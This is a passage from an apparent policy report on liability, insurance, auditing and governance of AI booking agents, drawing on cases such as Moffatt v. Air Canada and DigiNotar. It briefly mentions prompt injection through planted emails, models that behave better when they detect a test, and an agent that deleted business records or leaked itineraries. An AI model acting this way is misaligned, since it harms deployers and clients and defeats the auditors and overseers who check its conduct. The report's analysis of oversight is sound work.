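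Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

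The ruling has limited weight. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also gave the tribunal neither information about the chatbot's nature nor the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of a website against another, but a court might expect a booking agent to do so, since it can read both pages in seconds.

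Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, whereas the shopping assistant in Amazon v. Perplexity can make purchases. That case concerned hacking law, so the US appeals court didn't decide who pays for a wrong purchase. But the court treated the assistant as its user's tool, so a US customer would probably struggle to avoid responsibility for a purchase by blaming the assistant.

### The employee and the supplier

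In the Lisbon example, the airline misled nobody, so the company has to decide who within its own organisation should bear the loss. Employment law often limits how much of it an employee can be made to pay. German labour courts, for instance, don't make employees pay for slight carelessness at work, and usually divide the loss if the carelessness was more serious. This matters when an employee approves a payment without noticing the date. If the company charged her for every error she missed, she would be covering the losses of an agent whose settings she doesn't control.

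The company's claim against its supplier depends mainly on their contract, since UNCITRAL's model law does not cover that relationship. Suppliers of business software commonly promise no particular level of accuracy, exclude lost profits, and cap their liability at a year's fees. At 5,000 euros a month, the cap is 60,000 euros. A 400-euro ticket is far below that, but the company has no claim for breach if the supplier never promised correct bookings. If the agent leaked a confidential trip at a cost of 500,000 euros, the company would bear at least 440,000 of it.

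The company could ask for a narrower promise that is easier to enforce, such as a refund for every wrong fare after the first 100 each month. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, a US law firm's guide, recommends reviewing how contracts allocate liability before an agent deals with third parties. It also recommends documenting what the agent may do and who is responsible for it, because courts and regulators are likely to examine a company's safeguards after a failure.

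A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, but the company would have to prove that the supplier or developer failed to take reasonable care. Even then, English courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as a wasted fare, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant.

The EU planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves such claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Italy has since adopted its own decree, which took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, the decree helps people harmed by AI systems obtain evidence, lets them sue the defendant's liability insurer directly, and allows courts to presume causation unless the defendant disproves it.

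### Product liability in the EU

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains.

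Several of its provisions suit AI agents. In the text published by the Council of the EU, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. If a defective component causes the harm, the injured person can claim from both the component's maker and the maker of the finished product. A model's developer could therefore be liable alongside the agent's supplier. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. Courts should also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires.

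The company cannot recover the 400 euros under these rules because only natural persons can claim. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules cover only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, so a traveller who had paid for the ticket herself could not recover the money either. Similar limits would exclude the business records that Replit's agent deleted in 2025 but could allow a claim for family photographs deleted by a home assistant.

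EU member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. In a country without a national law, a claimant may have to rely on the older rules, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies.

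The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A booking agent sold before then can come under them after a substantial software update, because the update counts as placing the product on the market again.

The UK is still considering a similar change. In October 2026, its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

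### OpenAI's 2023 division of duties

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if everyone agreed in advance what each party should do. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an attempt to start such an agreement. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund.

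When an agent mistakenly buys an airline ticket, several parties could have prevented it. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let an unreliable agent make purchases, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and a party might be held responsible for something it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

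Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They propose seven practices that could develop into a shared baseline. After an accident, a court or insurer could then ask who had failed to prevent the harm by departing from that baseline. They call the firm that builds and runs the agent the "deployer". In the booking example, the supplier is the deployer, and the company and its employee are users.

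| Practice | Who should act | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Deployer or user | General tests exist, but companies still need their own |
| Restrict actions and require approval | Mainly deployer and user | OpenAI's Operator asked before purchases; Google's payment protocol uses signed consent |
| Set cautious default behaviour | Developer, with the deployer | Anthropic trains its models to pause instead of assuming |
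| Show the agent's reasoning and actions | Deployer | Many products display reasoning, which may not match how the model decided |
| Monitor automatically | Deployer or user | Claude Code uses a second model to check actions |
| Make actions traceable to a person | No single party; counterparties could demand it | NIST published identity principles, but current standards don't fully meet them |
| Let people stop the agent | Deployer, with the data centre as a backup | Stop controls exist, but don't always reach every linked agent |

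Companies have therefore adopted parts of the list as product features, but neither UNCITRAL's model law nor the EU directive makes the whole list a legal standard. A user can't enforce a practice against a supplier whose contract disclaims it, unless another law overrides the disclaimer.

OpenAI develops models, and most of the listed work falls on other parties. The white paper's technical reason is that a developer can't guarantee in advance how a model will behave. It also says responsibility should vary with the setting. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, but if a company sells the agent to consumers for personal use, more may fall on the company. The paper makes no firm recommendation on liability and doesn't cover protecting agents from hijacking.

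### What insurance can cover

Insurance works best for losses that are rare and large, but wrong tickets are frequent and small. At 99.9% success per step, the company expects about 40,000 euros of faulty bookings a month. An insurer would charge at least that much, plus its own costs. A policy with a 10,000-euro deductible on each claim would cover none of the tickets.

Leaked itineraries are easier to insure against once the company has made leaks rare. At one leak every two months, the average loss is 3 million euros a year, about seven times the agent's net savings of 420,000 euros. If blocking messages to outsiders reduced leaks to one every ten years, the average loss would fall to 50,000 euros a year. The company could pay a premium well above that and still save money.

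Existing policies may not cover either loss. A liability policy pays what the company owes to others, so it doesn't reimburse the company's own wasted fare. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has also written optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies for exclusions and territorial limits.

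In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for AI failures through policies developed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses an AI system before it is insured, and the policy covers losses if the system later performs worse than expected. Such a policy would not cover losses from the booking agent's usual 2% of faulty bookings, but it might cover losses if the rate rose to 6% after a model update.

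Insurance against agents' mistakes is riskier for the insurer when many customers use the same model, because one faulty update can bring claims from many of them on the same day. The insurer may therefore limit what it pays for any single model failure, and a company relying on the policy should ask about that limit.

### Recourse for small claims

Most of the company's losses are too small to justify an ordinary legal dispute. For example, a claim with an even chance of recovering 400 euros has an expected recovery of 200 euros. If it takes three hours of staff time, worth 180 euros, and a 100-euro fee, pursuing it costs 280 euros, so the company gives up. Even Moffatt's case, before a tribunal designed to be quick and cheap, took about 15 months from the first refund request to the decision.

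If a claim took only ten minutes of staff time, worth 10 euros, the company would pursue it whenever the chance of success was above 2.5%. A cheap system would also attract many weak claims, especially if agents file them. A small fee, refunded to winners, would discourage weak claims and keep good ones worth filing.

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, has introduced the Legal Context Protocol for purchases by AI agents. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes it as an open standard that lets agents find and verify legal terms, consent and dispute procedures. Its backers include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair, and any organisation with a web server can adopt it.

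The airline selling the Lisbon ticket could publish its terms in a form the agent can check before paying, including the refund conditions, the governing law and the body that hears disputes. A record that the agent accepted those terms would save the parties from arguing about which ones applied. The protocol wouldn't make the fare refundable or establish who caused the mistake.

The association has a commercial interest in more arbitration. A company should decide in advance whether its agent may agree to arbitration, because the agent could give up the company's right to go to court by accepting an arbitration clause to buy one ticket. The mandate should list the dispute terms the agent may accept, along with its spending limit.

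### Placing liability on the deployer or the developer

The best reason to hold the deployer liable is that it controls how the agent is used. The travel company decides whether the agent can make payments, which fares it may buy and when an employee must approve them. It also knows what a missed meeting would cost. If others paid for the errors, it would have little reason to prevent them.

The best reason to hold the developer liable is that only the developer can correct the model, which deployers often can't even inspect. Suppose a model fault costs 1,000 companies 2,000 euros each, and the developer could fix it for 200,000 euros. No single deployer would pay that much to avoid a 2,000-euro loss, but a developer liable for the full 2 million euros would.

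Making either the developer or the deployer fully liable would create problems. Developers that had to pay for every misuse of an agent might raise prices for careful and careless customers alike, or forbid useful but risky tasks. Deployers that had to pay for every model fault would bear losses they couldn't prevent, and a small firm might go bankrupt before it compensated the people harmed.

As a workable compromise, the deployer could compensate outsiders first, then recover the money from the supplier or developer if the logs show that the model was at fault. People harmed by the agent wouldn't have to work out which of several firms caused the error. This arrangement requires contracts that don't cap the deployer's recovery at a small fraction of the loss, and insurance in case the deployer can't pay. In the case of the wrong Thursday, the company would still bear the first 400 euros,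 but it could recover them if the supplier had accepted responsibility for such errors and the company's records showed that the model had misread a correct invitation.

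## Who checks the deployers and whether the public can trust them

A company that runs a booking agent can read its logs and count its faulty bookings. The client whose emails the agent opens and the airline that sells it tickets can't do either. To rely on the agent, they need someone else to check it, and a reason to believe whoever does.

### Why passengers don't inspect the aircraft

A passenger boards a plane without examining the engines, and a customer leaves her salary in a bank without reading its accounts. Other arrangements protect them:

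| | Air passenger | Bank customer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Rules for aircraft, crews and maintenance | Rules on how much capital a bank must hold |
| Independent checks | Government inspectors examine airlines | Auditors and supervisors examine the accounts |
| Investigation | A separate body looks for the cause of a crash | Authorities examine why a bank failed |
| Compensation | The airline pays for injuries, up to a limit without proof of fault | In the EU, deposit insurance pays up to 100,000 euros |
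| Penalties | The regulator can ground the airline | The supervisor can withdraw the bank's licence |

Each arrangement makes up for weaknesses in the others. A standard has little effect if nobody checks compliance. Inspectors miss things, so passengers also need investigators who can stop the same fault from causing a second crash. Under international rules, air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, which gives crews and engineers less reason to hide mistakes.

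Aviation's independent checks have failed too. The US regulator let Boeing employees do part of the 737 MAX's certification, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved new pilot training, which took 20 months in the United States. Investigators could obtain the evidence and regulators could stop the flights whether or not Boeing agreed.

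### How DigiNotar failed

Before a browser marks a connection as secure, it checks the website's digital certificate for evidence that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates, and browsers accept them from any authority on their lists. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, was on those lists and also issued certificates for the Dutch government.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Anyone with that certificate who could redirect internet traffic could impersonate Gmail and read people's mail. Users at around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, encountered it.

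DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't alert the public or the browser makers. A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm at the end of August after Chrome showed a warning. Chrome had a short built-in list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

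DigiNotar had passed its audits. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found outdated software, a weak password and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

The penalty was harsher than Boeing's, so a lack of penalties doesn't explain the failure. A plane crash is impossible to hide and an outside body investigates it, but a false certificate looks like a real one, and the only organisation that had discovered the break-in kept quiet for about six weeks. Browser makers later responded by requiring authorities to enter certificates in public logs, where website owners can see any certificate issued for their sites.

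An agent's mistakes are often hard to notice. A traveller will notice a wrong ticket, but a company director may never find out that an agent sent their itinerary to a stranger. Institutions that oversee agents therefore need a way for affected people to discover the harm, as well as audits and penalties.

### What exists for agents

| Measure | Force | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Under way since February 2026 |
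| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Published in January, updated in May 2026 |
| Singapore's accreditation of AI testing firms | Voluntary | Announced in October 2026 |
| Ten incident practices from US agencies | Voluntary | Published in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Published in 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Partly in force; duties for high-risk uses still to come |
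| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Audits from 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | Says who offers audits, not how good they are | Planned |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines at the end of December |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Made in September 2026 |

Singapore has done the most for ordinary deployers. Under its framework, companies should assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and prepare the agent's users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the May update added case studies, including some on agents supplied by third parties. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reports that in October the government published a testing kit that checks which tools an agent used, what data it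 accessed and what it decided.

Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* adds that Singapore will accredit outside firms that test AI. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* quotes the responsible minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that consumer protection law still applies. According to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), the government is considering stricter measures for the riskiest uses.

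NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a US initiative that coordinates industry-written standards, supports shared protocols and funds research on agent identity and security. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that the resulting guidance will become a de facto standard. This is plausible because courts may consider NIST's recommendations when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and large customers can write the guidance into contracts. The article also claims that agent risk is already a compliance obligation, but voluntary guidelines can't create one by themselves.

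NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices to help organisations prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents in which agents exceed their task. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents but may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls them the first government effort of this kind, although Singapore had published its framework for deployers nine months earlier.

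The definition of an incident leaves gaps for the booking company. An unauthorised payment can count, but National Law Review explains that the agencies treat an act caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. A fraudulent 400-euro payment might fall outside the definition if a planted email caused it, even though the company loses the same money. Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security firm, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave affected third parties exposed. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties, but no outsider can enforce this.

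ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and companies can have an outside body certify that they meet it. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* applies the standard to agents from registration to retirement. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling errors but not that errors are rare, so a company whose agent gets 2% of bookings wrong could still qualify.

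The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the legal duties attached to an agent depend mostly on its use. The Act lists sorting job applications as a high-risk use, but not booking travel. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it. For most uses on the list, however, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside check.

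The White House Accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. It mainly covers hacking and weapons risks, so it would not address everyday errors such as a ticket booked for the wrong Thursday. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date.

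Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks a public promise can still face legal trouble, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days, until early February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

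Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they would check the firms that develop models, not the thousands of companies that deploy them.

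International bodies have mostly made proposals so far. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 22 leaders signed a call in September for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of AI models before release. The United States and China didn't sign. Singapore has proposed a UN convention, and the General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

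If the booking agent harms someone today, the institutions that can put it right are mostly older than AI agents: the card issuer, the courts and the data protection authority. Newer measures include many standards and a growing number of promised checks. No independent body has the ongoing job of investigating failures of deployed agents and telling other deployers what went wrong.

### What an auditor would inspect

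The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus provides a useful checklist. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries for the Consensus, including people from governments, universities and AI companies. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Three concern an agent's access, identity and records, and three its behaviour in tests, under attack and alongside other agents. The other four concern whether people can monitor, stop, understand and oversee it while it runs. An auditor could test most of them directly on the booking agent:

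| Principle | What the auditor does | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and traceable identity | Compares the agent's access with its mandate, then cancels a token to see whether access ends | Whether an employee has lent the agent her password |
| Auditability | Picks 50 charges from the card statement and traces each to a request | Why the model chose that flight |
| Validated deployment | Tests trips that the company hasn't used before | How often rare failures occur |
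| Adversarial resilience | Plants instructions in a test mailbox | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Multi-agent stability | Runs the agent with the search firm's agent | How agents outside the test would behave |
| Interruptibility | Stops the agent between payment and confirmation | Whether staff would press the button in time |
| Human oversight | Inserts a booking request with the wrong date | Whether employees check as carefully after the audit |

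The auditor should start from the card statement, because the company's log can't reveal a payment that it missed.

Sampling can catch common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a company handles 60,000 bookings a year and one in 10,000 leaks a confidential trip, there are six leaks a year, but a sample of 300 bookings has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

It is much easier to test whether an agent can send email to outside addresses at all than to estimate how often the model would do so. If the mail server refuses every attempt, the auditor has good evidence that this route is closed. Auditors can usually reach firmer conclusions about a limit in the infrastructure than about a model's behaviour, so good infrastructure makes institutional trust easier to justify by giving outsiders something they can verify.

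Past failures are hard to explain, even with a thorough audit. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. If an agent misreads an invitation 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that replaying the booking 20 times will produce no error. Ordinary security monitoring may also miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour.

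Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues consider a major problem for safety evaluation. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test would make an audit too favourable. Auditors can reduce this risk by studying records of real work, but those records contain clients' private messages.

Audits also go out of date. If a company changes its model a month after a yearly audit, then for the next eleven months its certificate describes an agent it no longer uses. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose paper Biometric Update summarises, argues that a risk rating should cover a model as deployed and that evaluators should revisit the rating after updates or failed safeguards. Auditors also lack an agreed form of evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still planning its guidance on logs, monitoring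 and how to exchange technical evidence.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

People often use AI without trusting it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Many said they had relied on its output at work without checking its accuracy. Most said that assurances such as independent verification would make them more willing to trust AI, though they may never read an audit. The questions concerned AI in general, so the figures don't measure willingness to let an agent spend money.

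Businesses have similar doubts about agents in particular. Bengio and colleagues report that uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists building public trust among the initiative's aims.

More trust is useful only if the agents deserve it. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests, yet most of Anthropic's paid testers also approved a dangerous command. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, most respondents were confident that they could see their agents, but a larger share of organisations had agents they didn't know about. Conversely, an airline may refuse a small travel firm it has never heard of, even if the firm has tested its agent thoroughly.

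An audit helps outsiders tell these cases apart only if careless deployers usually fail it. Let s be the share of deployers that run their agents properly, g the share of those that pass, and b the share of careless deployers that pass. The share of certified deployers that deserve their certificate is

g × s / (g × s + b × (1 − s))

Suppose 80% of deployers are sound and 95% of these pass certification. If only 10% of careless deployers pass, 97% of certified deployers are sound. If 60% of careless deployers pass, the figure falls to 86%, barely better than the 80% chance that a deployer picked at random is sound. A weak certificate, like the TRUSTe privacy seals, can also do harm, for example if an airline relies on it and stops making its own checks.

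### Objections to relying on audits and standards

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

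AI regulators could copy the study's remedy of paying auditors from a common fund, although an agent's reliability is harder to measure than smoke. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Singapore's accreditation could exclude incompetent testing firms, but it doesn't remove their incentive to please clients. Fusco would require evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest, which is a weaker remedy than a common fund.

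Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under scrutiny. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and its first account of the Medicare breach was wrong about credentials. Independent records help, as they did when Google's own list exposed the false DigiNotar certificate. The booking company can't alter the card issuer's or the airline's records, so an auditor who gets them directly relies less on the company's honesty. For a model developer, the nearest equivalent may be evaluators with permanent access, if they can publish findings the developer dislikes.

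Large companies help write many of the standards. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore consulted major technology firms and companies that sell AI assurance. The article also quotes a Google executive promoting the company's own A2A and AP2 protocols. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared international evaluation and reporting. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

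The cost of compliance supports this warning to some extent. If a yearly audit costs 20,000 euros, it would take about 5% of the 420,000 euros the travel company saves each year at 99.9% success per step. A firm with 100 bookings a month would save only 8,400 euros a year, less than half the price of the audit. Companies that run these systems know how they fail, so regulators should not exclude them. Regulators could instead publish drafts for anyone to criticise and scale the checks to the possible harm. NIST (2026) is taking comments on its draft catalogue of attacks on agents until 18 December.

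Rules also lag behind the technology. Singapore could revise its voluntary framework after four months, whereas Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting lasting duties into law and leaving technical details to standards that are easier to change. Those duties could include naming an accountable owner, keeping records and reporting serious failures.

Bengio and colleagues write in the Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This is the Consensus's best support for the claim that institutions matter. It also finds that shared tools make some of the ten principles fairly easy to put into practice, while methods for multi-agent systems are still at the research stage, where audits can do less.

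### What governments should and need not provide

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of the infrastructure agents need. Customers prefer agents they can control, which gives developers a reason to offer spending limits, sandboxes, monitoring and undo functions. Websites want to block harmful agents and admit paying customers, so they have a reason to develop ways to tell the two apart. Existing internet standards bodies can coordinate the protocols.

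Chan expects companies to do less about systemic risks, such as one planted text that hijacks agents at many firms. A customer choosing a booking agent is unlikely to ask how it affects everyone else. Governments created comparable protections in finance only after disasters. US regulators standardised automatic pauses in share trading after the 1987 crash, and Congress set up a council to monitor risks across the financial system after the 2008 crisis.

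Commercial interests can also conflict with those of users. A provider might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for certain purchases. Chan compares this to credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges. He also worries about neutrality, since a platform could give its own agents faster access than a rival's, and about interoperability, since a company could make it hard to move an agent's reputation to another service.

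| Gap | What Chan thinks governments should do now |
|---|---|
| Checking a government ID that an agent presents | Provide access to the verification system |
| Security, neutrality and users' interests | Monitor, for example by having consumer agencies test new agents |
| Interoperability | Monitor, and perhaps bring companies together to agree on standards |
| Systemic risks | Monitor, and gather information about agents in critical infrastructure |

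Only the first gap clearly requires a government, because nobody else can confirm that an official ID is genuine. Chan doesn't think the evidence justifies regulation or new public institutions yet, but he would consider them if monitoring showed that private infrastructure was failing.

Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. If the booking agent had depended on one of them, staff would have had to make about 3,000 bookings themselves. The order also raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could have it reviewed, so government power needs checks too.

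As Chan predicts, private companies have built payment protocols and identity schemes for agents without waiting for governments. But several of the schemes compete, and Amazon's attempts to keep other companies' agents out of its store have already made neutrality a practical issue.

Chan acknowledges that companies don't always respond rationally to incentives, and that government action could also fail. Officials may lack the technical skill, lobbying may weaken what they build, and people may avoid a government system because they fear surveillance. Monitoring is cheaper and easier to reverse than building infrastructure, but it still requires agencies that can detect a problem. Australia's government learned from OpenAI that an agent had been inside its Medicare portal.
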